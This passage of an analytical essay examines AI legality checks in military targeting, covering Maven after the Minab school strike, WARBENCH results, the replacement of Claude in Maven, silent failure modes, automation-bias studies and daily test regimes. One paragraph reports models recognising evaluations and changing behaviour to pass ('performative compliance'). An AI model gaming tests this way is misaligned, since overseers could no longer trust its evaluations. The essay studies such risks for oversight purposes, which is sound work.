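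The changes to Maven after the school strike at Minab address factual errors about targets, which were the problem there. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes by CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. But it cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst resolves a flag in Maven and nobody updates the database, other software that reads the same entry may still treat a school as a military compound.

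The Pentagon has also reported adding a "civilian environment layer" to Maven and developing an AI assistant for the same kind of work. It says this work cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate.

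### How well language models judge legality

The most relevant measurement for a legality check comes from a small experiment within a larger study, *WARBENCH* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). Five language models each judged whether military plans in 27 scenarios broke the law, once with checklists written by experts in military law and once without guidance. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of human experts. The published percentages imply that 14 of the plans were unlawful and 13 lawful, which gives the following counts.

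| Model | Unlawful plans missed, with checklist | Unlawful plans missed, no checklist | Lawful plans wrongly flagged, with checklist | Lawful plans wrongly flagged, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Together, the models missed 37 percent of the unlawful plans without checklists and 16 percent with them. In the earlier worked example, people who relaxed their own checking were better off only if the protection caught more than 80 percent of the errors they missed. The models would just pass that threshold with checklists but fall well short without them. However, the example used invented figures, and with only 14 unlawful plans, one more miss changes a model's rate by seven percentage points.

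In the main part of the study, nine models acted as commanders and wrote plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Li and colleagues measured how often each model complied when the law restricted what it could do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 76 and 82 percent, and three small ones that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 percent. Claude, GPT and DeepSeek also judged the plans, including their own, though they had to follow the experts' checklists.

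Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 percent. Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model failed to identify the legal issue, rather than because it identified the issue and went ahead anyway.

Some models refused to answer some of the scenarios. Across all nine models, refusal rates and legal compliance rates have a correlation of about 0.7, mainly because the small models rarely refused and rarely complied. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe refusal rates as "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. They cite Claude, which refused less often than Gemini (8.1 percent against 10.3 percent) but complied with the law more often.

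The topics that models refused to discuss are better evidence that refusals do not correspond to what the law prohibits. The three closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused a scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although those were just as violent. A refusal may therefore indicate a politically sensitive topic, and a commander can't assume that a plan is lawful because a model answered.

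An older experiment found large differences between models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 make decisions for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also chose targets with higher casualty scores as a crisis continued, with the average rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall used ordinary public models and does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

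Choosing a lawful action is also a different task from detecting that someone else's plan is unlawful. A model that plans badly might still be good at detecting unlawful plans, and only the 27-scenario experiment tested this directly.

Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026. The leading companies have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes, but there is little public evidence of how much better they are at this task. Shoker and Dorsey write that AI companies' pre-release tests do not cover international law or military decision support. They also argue that a model's score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of how people use it under time pressure in a chain of command.

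### Replacing the model inside Maven

A commander can use the same screen every day while the model behind it changes. Maven went through such a change in 2026.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language functions. The Pentagon then demanded a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official calls it unworkable for Claude to block some applications unexpectedly. The Pentagon also argued that a vendor should not insert itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon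 officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The dispute was about uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, so Anthropic's exceptions were not legality checks. But the outcome changed which model any legal function in Maven would rely on. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost its appeal in September.

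The military did not switch all at once. In March, American forces were reportedly using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. The same month, a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). An Army officer and a Marine could therefore have asked Maven the same question and received answers from different models, or the Marine might have had no language model at all.

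Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That month, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported how widely the military was using the platform. In October, Palantir's technology chief told CBS that the replacement had no operational impact. He added that people building AI applications choose which models to use. People who use those applications may not know which model the builder chose.

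Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Neither official is reported to have compared how well the models answer legal questions, though the Pentagon may have done so in secret. Speed and user satisfaction are poor substitutes for that comparison, because a busy staff might find a model easier to work with if it misses more violations and so raises fewer objections. But the new models may also be better than Claude at spotting unlawful strikes.

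Replacing a model can also break the software around it. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites a Reuters report that Maven used multiple prompts (the text that instructs a model) and workflows built with Claude. Suppose one prompt tells the model to begin its reply with "LEGAL CONCERN" if it finds a problem, and another program warns the commander when it detects those exact words. If a new model writes "Legal issue" instead, no warning appears even though the model found the problem. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed similarly, when a drug's code changed but the rule still looked for the old one.

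A supplier can also change what its model may do while the model is in use. Scientific American reported that OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours after Anthropic was blacklisted, and then added limits on surveillance. A user's knowledge of what the model will accept could be out of date a month later.

### Other ways a check can lapse

There appears to be no public record of an AI legality check failing in military use. Some conditions that could cause such a failure are documented, but their effect on these checks is still an inference.

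| Cause of a silent lapse | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stale input data | The American target database still listed the Minab school as part of a military compound | A legality check that used the database would have passed the target |
| Replaced or updated model | Maven stopped using Claude in 2026 | The new models miss different violations |
| Changed instructions or rules of engagement | Models missed more unlawful plans without checklists | A careless edit or an outdated rule would weaken a check in use |
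| Fallback to a smaller model | Small models complied far less often in tests, and compressed ones less still | A military system would switch to one without alerting the user |
| Wording the model does not recognise as a legal question | Models in tests often failed to identify the relevant legal constraints | Ordinary military phrasing would make this more likely |
| Different behaviour outside tests | Models have adjusted their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation | A legality check would pass its tests and fail on real orders |

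New safeguards can become outdated too. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon centre that developed Maven's civilian environment layer shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. If nobody else updates the layer, its information about schools and clinics will gradually become less accurate, but the display will look the same.

Data can also go missing. Li and colleagues deleted parts of their scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the models' plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 with the full text to 0.74 with 40 percent removed and 0.52 with 60 percent removed. The models often based their plans on whatever remained, such as the number of troops on each side, and did not generally become more cautious or ask for the missing information. Replacing 40 percent of the information with conflicting reports did more damage than deleting it, lowering Claude's score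 to 0.48. These scores measure tactics, not legal judgement, but a legality check that lost its data on where civilians were sheltering might similarly assess a strike without it and report no problem.

Rules of engagement can change overnight. Suppose a headquarters that let commanders approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians now requires a general's approval for any expected civilian death. If nobody updates the check's instructions, it will apply the old rules and pass a strike expected to kill five, even if its model and data are perfect.

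Engineers could weaken a check while trying to make it faster. In *WARBENCH*, models complied with the law 3.8 percentage points more often, on average, when they reasoned before answering. Turning this reasoning off would save time but lose some of that benefit. Removing a long checklist from the instructions could do more harm, because the models missed many more unlawful plans without one.

A unit that loses its connection to a data centre might have to fall back on a smaller model and run the check on a laptop. Engineers often compress models for such machines by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed the three small models from 16 bits per number to 4, compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, from 35 to 12 percent for Phi-3 Mini and from 38.5 to 14.5 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. The models' tactical scores fell by a smaller proportion, so a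 commander might find the plans only somewhat worse even though most of the legal compliance had gone. There is no public evidence that Maven has such a fallback.

Wording matters because people do not always present a legal problem as one. The GenAI.mil user described survivors clinging to wreckage and asked whether killing them broke the rules. A planner might instead ask the software to schedule a second strike on "remaining personnel" at a set of coordinates. The model could treat this as a scheduling task and return a time and a weapon without checking whether the people there were wounded or shipwrecked, and the answer would look normal to the planner.

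Such lapses may also be hard to find by testing. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. She calls the legal version "performative compliance", in which a model has learned to appear law-abiding when someone is checking. The experiments did not involve the law of armed conflict, so it is uncertain whether a legality check would behave this way. If it did, a daily test with a dummy order, like the one in the hospital pharmacy example, would reveal the problem only if the model could not tell the dummy from a real order.

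## Would commanders come to depend on a legality check?

If a commander and his lawyers still review every strike themselves, a legality check can fail without doing much harm. The concern is that they would gradually stop. The argument goes as follows:

1. People who work with a dependable check search less for themselves.
2. Commanders and their lawyers would respond as pilots and clinicians do.
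3. Legality checks will sometimes lapse unseen.
4. So some unlawful orders will pass that somebody would otherwise have questioned.

The experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues support the claim that people search less when they have a dependable check, although the size of the effect varied considerably. It is less certain that soldiers would do the same with a legal question, and researchers have only recently begun to test soldiers at all.

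### Experiments on military decisions

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After most decisions, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate amount and 16 percent among those with the most.

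Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But switching is not always a mistake, since half the recommendations were correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did count mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public. These estimates account for the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

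They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials. That would make distrust a much bigger problem than dependence, but the figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice. Because the analysis covers 516, it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and so had nothing to change, may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

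The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to reconsider. These errors matter most for a legality check, since a commander whose check has lapsed sees no objection. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training". Officials would presumably describe an approved legality check in similar terms.

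*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found that Israeli military personnel were wary of AI. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if collateral damage would be high. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

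Comparing AI with human officers does not show how carefully people would have checked without any advice. The aid in this study also supplied reasons to strike, so participants who distrusted it became more cautious. But a commander who distrusts a legality check may ignore its warnings and become less cautious.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closest to testing a legal judgement. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and asked them whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement determined the correct answer. Some films had labels, either accurate or wrong, like those that object-recognition software produces.

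The labels made no statistically significant difference. Judging by the published estimates for the sharper films in one series, trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only 29 percent of the time when he had a camera. Accurate labels could therefore have prevented many mistaken shootings, but apparently prevented few. However, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong.

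The trainees could also look at the stranger for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller report on the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. A commander cannot tell by looking at a video feed whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive.

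Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average stated trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. A legality check that only advises, and leaves the decision to a person, has some of the features these officers preferred. The survey did not test how they would use such a check under a heavy workload.

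None of these experiments tested a legality check, and none set out to test military lawyers. The University of Amsterdam's *LegAId* project plans to study AI legal assistants in armed forces but has not published results. The experiments provide some evidence that soldiers resist wrong advice better than civilians when they can judge the matter themselves, but no evidence that soldiers would notice if a warranted legal objection never came.

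### Distrust, and advice from people

Some commanders will dislike having software judge their orders, but that would protect them from dependence only if they distrusted its approvals as much as its objections. A commander who wants to strike has a motive to dispute an objection but not an approval. Similarly, the English prescribers expected their software to catch errors but also clicked away its warnings.

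It is hard to tell from history which attitude is more common. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, attribute the disaster to human errors combined with misidentification by the system. The case could therefore show either that the crew trusted the system too little or that the system was wrong.

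Human legal advice can also be wrong, and commanders can ignore it or depend on it too much. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. If commanders treat legal advice the same way, some may already let their lawyers decide the legal question, and software would only shift their dependence from the lawyers to the software.

Relying on software would still differ from relying on a lawyer. A lawyer who has not seen the latest intelligence can say so, and a commander notices when the lawyer is absent, but similar lapses in software may be harder to notice. A tired lawyer's mistake affects only the strikes that lawyer reviews, but if a bad update makes software overlook wounded fighters, every headquarters that uses it may make the same mistake on the same day.

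A check might help most where there are no lawyers, for instance in a small unit that must return artillery fire within minutes. The check can't lead the unit's commander to neglect legal review, because he has none, and even a mediocre check could catch something he would have missed. But he has also had less practice with legal questions, and nobody with him is likely to notice if the check stops working.

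### Learning that an order was unlawful

Pilots who stall an aircraft usually find out soon, though the Air France crew never understood what was happening, whereas a commander who approves an unlawful strike may never find out. The strike report records that the target building was destroyed, and only someone who investigates on the ground learns that families were living there.

As an invented example, suppose a commander approves 200 strikes that passed a legality check, and four of them are unlawful. If each unlawful strike has a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered, there is about an 81 percent chance that he hears of none. It would then seem to him that the check had been right all 200 times. Skitka's students made many errors with an aid they knew was sometimes wrong, and this commander would have less reason to doubt the check.

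Better information after a strike could help. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, notes that the Maven targeting platform can make damage reports more reliable, so planners can use them for later decisions. She adds that the law of war does not generally require an assessment after every attack. Damage reports concentrate on what a strike destroyed, so they may not show who was inside.

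### What follows if checks lapse

A check can fail unseen in so many ways that some unseen failures are very likely. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) summarises a former American intelligence analyst's account of how stale the underlying data can become, which he gave in a Sky documentary about the Minab strike. He alleged that facility records went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He also said that his agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran.

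Dependence on a legality check lets an unlawful order through only if the check misses the problem and staff who would otherwise have caught it have relaxed. Someone would also have had to be willing to act on their doubts. According to CNN's sources, commanders at Minab had warnings and went ahead anyway.

Over thousands of strikes this will probably happen sometimes, so the conclusion that some unlawful orders would pass is sound. But as in the earlier worked example, commanders could depend on the check as predicted and still approve fewer unlawful strikes overall than they would without it, unless lapses were long or common.

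### The duty to verify a target

The law allows commanders to rely on software but sets a standard for how carefully they must check. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

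The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Ezekannagha quotes its examples, which include checking how reliable the information is, comparing locations with no-strike lists, and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals. Software could do part of each task. But a commander who knew that the no-strike list was empty, or that nobody had reviewed the target for seven years, could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution by running the software.

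Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions begins well before the commander sees a target on a screen. It applies when a force decides which groups it may lawfully attack, how to recognise their members, and which features the software should look for. Each of these decisions can increase the risk of attacking a civilian. On this view, a headquarters that lets a legality check's data go out of date may have failed to take a feasible precaution, even if the commander who relied on the check had no reason to doubt it.

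### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

A commander who attacks a school because every record available to him shows a barracks has made a mistake of fact. If he knows that two men are shipwrecked and helpless but believes the law lets him kill them, he has made a mistake of law.

Criminal law treats mistakes of fact and mistakes of law differently. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A mistake about whether the law forbids a type of conduct does not excuse a defendant, with narrow exceptions. The United States is not a party to the statute, but its military courts follow a broadly similar rule.

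No court appears to have ruled on a commander who relied on an AI legality check, so the following table is inferred from the general rules.

| What happened | Whether "the system raised no objection" could help the commander |
|---|---|
| The data wrongly showed a barracks, and he had no reason to doubt it | Probably, if no further check was feasible |
| The screen showed that the civilian data was out of date | Very little, because he knew that the check was incomplete |
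| The check could not recognise surrender, but he had seen the white flag | No, because he knew the important fact himself |
| The check wrongly said that he could attack shipwrecked survivors | Generally no, because his mistake was about the law |
| The check passed a strike whose expected civilian deaths were plainly excessive | Little, because weighing them was his responsibility |

An honest mistake may save a commander from conviction without making the attack lawful. If his country could feasibly have discovered that the building was a school, it may have broken its duty to verify targets even though no individual is guilty of a crime. A commander's superiors can also discipline him for carelessness that falls short of a war crime, as happened after Kunduz.

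Woodcock and Dorsey treat what a commander knew, or should have known, as a key factor in whether a decision was reasonable. They argue that if analysts had recorded doubts about the school at Minab, commanders should have known of the risk. This standard is hard to apply when a legality check fails without warning. The commander does not know that the check has failed, and whether he should know depends on what he has learned from his training and his screen about how it works.

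### Opposing legal views

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that AI targeting aids will gradually lower the legal standard. The law judges a commander by what was reasonable and feasible in the circumstances. If approving targets at high speed becomes normal, a court or an inquiry may come to accept a few seconds of attention as reasonable and to treat more civilian deaths as the result of reasonable mistakes. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that "friction is not inefficiency", because the slow parts of the process are where people verify and doubt.

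Ezekannagha is more favourable to AI. She argues that using it can be a feasible precaution, because it lets a commander consider information that no staff could read in time. She also asks whether a commander who fails to use or understand such a system could breach the duty to assess the available information in good faith. If so, commanders could face legal pressure to use a legality check, which would probably make them more dependent on it.

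On both views, passing the check is not enough to justify a strike. Ezekannagha thinks the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a recommendation as though it had already settled whether the strike is proportionate. Woodcock and Dorsey also object to operators who only approve what the software produces.

They differ more on speed. Ezekannagha writes that the law tolerates fewer precautions when a unit has to return fire quickly, and expects more when there is time to plan. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of recent operations, or about 52 an hour. Lack of time seems a weaker excuse for relying on the software when a force plans thousands of strikes in advance than when an artillery crew is under fire, because the force has partly chosen its own pace.

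Supporters of AI targeting also point to the human checks that follow it. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, answers the charge that fast AI targeting neglects precautions by noting that Israeli military procedures include several steps to confirm that a target is military. This is a good answer as long as the people responsible for those steps carefully check each target. If they have come to assume that the software has already done so, they will catch far fewer mistakes, even though the procedure remains in place.

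Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful strikes. The law permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to, and they leave many alone, partly because they cannot find or strike them all. In his example, a human staff finds 100 targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. A legality check could remove another obstacle by clearing them all quickly. A commander who treated each clearance as a reason to strike would be deliberately going to the legal limit, much as an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back to fly at the limit set by the aircraft's protections. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical and he has not measured the effect, but it implies that even a perfect check could lead to more destruction.

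### What happens to the human checks

People may check less carefully once a machine has checked first. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that when an AI system called Lavender marked someone as a militant, Israeli operators checked only that the target was male. Wolf, who uses the report as an illustration, notes that others dispute its factual basis. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the limited checking was a policy, and training operators to be more sceptical would not have changed it.

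An armed force can also remove the people who check whether its actions are legal. The United States has recently lost some of them, though mostly for reasons that seem unrelated to AI. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. That September, the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Both decisions came before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December, and nothing in the public record suggests that officials expected software to do the lawyers' work.

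The cuts to staff who work on civilian harm went deeper. A 2022 plan committed the Pentagon to hiring such staff and investigating harm more consistently. According to Thompson and colleagues, the administration had cut the programme's funding and personnel by about two thirds by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. They also report, as Shoker and Dorsey did, a fall from 40 people to nine. That is a cut of more than three quarters, so the two figures may cover different things. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives.

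Thompson and colleagues mostly blame the administration's hostility to legal restraints, and quote Hegseth's preference for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". They also write that the administration replaced human analysts with AI assessments, but they do not say which analysts or which software they mean, so this does not show that AI caused the cuts.

Whatever the reason for the cuts, they could still make commanders more dependent on a legality check. A headquarters that has lost its reviewers has more use for software and fewer people who could notice when it fails. Sources told CNN that a shortage of civilian-harm staff had probably contributed to the strike on the school at Minab. A headquarters may also learn less from its mistakes. Thompson and colleagues write that the administration scrapped the Pentagon's civilian-harm database, where an analyst might have looked up how often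 strikes that passed every check had killed civilians.

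## Keeping people able to act when a check is missing

A headquarters can prepare for lapses in a legality check by making sure people learn of them quickly, and by keeping some staff in practice at judging strikes without the software. Hospitals, airlines and airports already use most of the methods for doing this, and researchers have tested a few. Nobody appears to have tried any of them with a legality check, so any claim about how well they would work for a commander is an inference.

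### Labels that reveal a lapse

A blank screen can mean that a check found nothing or that it never ran. To distinguish the two, the display could label every strike "Not checked" from the start and change the label to "Checked, no objection" only after the software had finished. If the software crashed or lost its connection, "Not checked" would stay on the screen even if nobody had noticed the fault.

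A completed check should also show the dates of its data and the version of its model, for instance "target record reviewed 2016, civilian data from 06:00 today, rules of engagement of 3 May, model 4.1". For the target, it should give the date when somebody last confirmed what the building was. A database copied this morning can contain an entry nobody has examined for ten years, and the copy date would make that entry look new.

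There is little evidence on whether people read such labels. Several airline pilots in Bhana's survey said they read each change of automation mode aloud so that the other pilot would look too. They thought this kept them alert, but the survey did not measure errors. Bhana also notes that monitoring an aircraft's status takes more conscious effort than flying it by hand, so every extra line on a display adds to that effort.

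People can also look at a display without taking it in. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft. Eleven accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, although five of them had opened every reading needed to spot the error. Four of those five seemed not to have registered what they saw. Reading a target's review date aloud before each approval takes an officer a few seconds, but after a hundred strikes he may no longer notice what he is reading.

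### Stopping or carrying on

When a check is unavailable, the system can hold every strike until the check is restored or let commanders proceed without it. Hospitals face a related choice when a doctor enters a dangerous order. In *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool*, the Leapfrog Group (2025), a nonprofit that rates American hospitals, recommends a hard limit only for orders that nothing could justify, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid. It considers such orders very rare. For other dangerous orders, a warning that the doctor can override may be enough.

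Some hospitals have removed the spinal route from the vincristine menu, so doctors cannot select it and need no alert, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. Targeting software could similarly prevent planners from selecting a site on the no-strike list.

A strike that nobody has checked may well be lawful. A planned attack on a warehouse can usually wait an hour, but a unit under artillery fire cannot. A force could hold planned strikes until the check was working again or a lawyer had reviewed them, and let units defending themselves proceed with "Not checked" in the record.

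Commanders in a hurry might then call too many strikes urgent. The nurses in Bogotá ran a third of their infusions outside the drug library, and the officers at Kunduz believed that troops needed help at once. Counting the urgent strikes and reviewing them afterwards would discourage misuse. Holding the other strikes for review also requires enough lawyers. If they can review 40 strikes a day and planners produce 200, the backlog grows by 160 a day, and the pressure to lift the hold grows with it.

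### Test orders in hospitals

A check that runs normally but misses violations would still display "Checked, no objection". Somebody has to test the check on cases with known answers to find this kind of failure.

American hospitals do this with their ordering systems, using a test that the Leapfrog Group administers. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Staff enter invented patients into the hospital's records system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes whether the system gives a warning or blocks the order. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital cannot do well by reporting an alert for everything. Staff have six hours to finish.

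| Dangerous test orders | Average share detected, 2009 | Average share detected, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Basic checks cover problems such as allergies and drug interactions. Most of the advanced checks also need facts about the patient's condition, such as kidney function. Co and colleagues put recent test scores at about 75 percent. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so part of the improvement may reflect which hospitals volunteered.

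A legality check might similarly be good at matching coordinates with a no-strike list but bad at judgements that depend on who is in the building. Co and colleagues found that many hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in their records, so the system cannot warn about drugs that harm a fetus. A headquarters would have the same difficulty keeping track of where civilians are.

According to TechTarget's *Leapfrog*, 90 percent of hospitals met the Leapfrog Group's standard for computerised ordering in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2018. The standard requires a system to alert doctors to at least 60 percent of the test's serious errors, so a system can meet it and still miss four in ten.

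Hospitals with better scores seem to injure fewer patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point rise in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Co and colleagues give the same study's result as a 43 percent reduction. If every five-point rise cut injuries by that much, the national improvement between 2009 and 2018 would have eliminated about 70 percent of them, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with good alerts are probably careful in other ways too.

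Co and colleagues also tested a commercial drug database with all its alerts switched on, before any hospital had adapted it. It detected 94 percent of the dangerous orders. Hospitals using the same product averaged between 61 and 69 percent from 2017 to 2019, and in 2018 individual hospitals scored from 24 to 100 percent. The product detected every drug unsuitable for an older patient, but the hospitals detected only 22 percent of these on average.

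Part of this gap is deliberate, because hospitals switch alerts off so that doctors aren't overloaded with them. Two of the five researchers also work for the company that makes the database. But results varied among hospitals using the same product, which suggests that a legality check's score in the developer's laboratory would be weak evidence of how it performs at a headquarters. To measure that, test orders would have to pass through the same instructions, data feeds and screens as real ones.

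Public grades may encourage hospitals to fix what the test finds. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) compared hospitals that scored just under 50 percent in 2017 with those just above, which received a better grade. The hospitals with the worse grade improved by about eight percentage points more the next year, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 17. Only the gain in basic checks was statistically significant. An armed force would probably keep its scores secret, but it could report them to an inspector outside the chain of command.

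### A daily test for a legality check

A fault that appears just after an annual test can go undetected for almost a year. Classen and colleagues recommend testing after software upgrades as well. A headquarters could test its legality check every morning.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff test the check each day with 20 orders known to be unlawful and some lawful ones. The check normally catches 95 percent of unlawful orders, so it misses one of the 20 on average. The staff investigate whenever it misses four or more in a day.

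If m is the chance of missing any one order, and the misses are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is:

P(k) = [20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × m^k × (1 − m)^(20 − k)

Adding up the chances for four or more misses gives the following results.

| True detection rate | Days with four or more misses |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 70% | 89% |

If the check were working normally, the staff would investigate about six false alarms a year. If detection fell to 70 percent, they would probably find out the same morning and almost certainly by the next. If it fell to 90 percent, they would take about a week on average to find out, even though the check would be missing twice as many unlawful orders as before.

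Counting only the total number of misses can hide a serious fault. Suppose two of the 20 orders are attacks on fighters who are surrendering, and a software update stops the check from detecting surrender. It now misses both orders every day, but the total reaches four on only about 23 percent of days. Staff who sorted the results by type would see both misses on the first morning. A working check would miss both on only one day in 400.

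Tests reveal only the kinds of failure they cover. If none of the 20 orders involves surrender, the check could score perfectly for years without being able to recognise a surrender. If each test order comes with its own description of the target, the check will pass even when the real target database is ten years out of date. To detect stale data, the staff would need to submit real buildings that have recently changed use, such as a barracks that is now a clinic.

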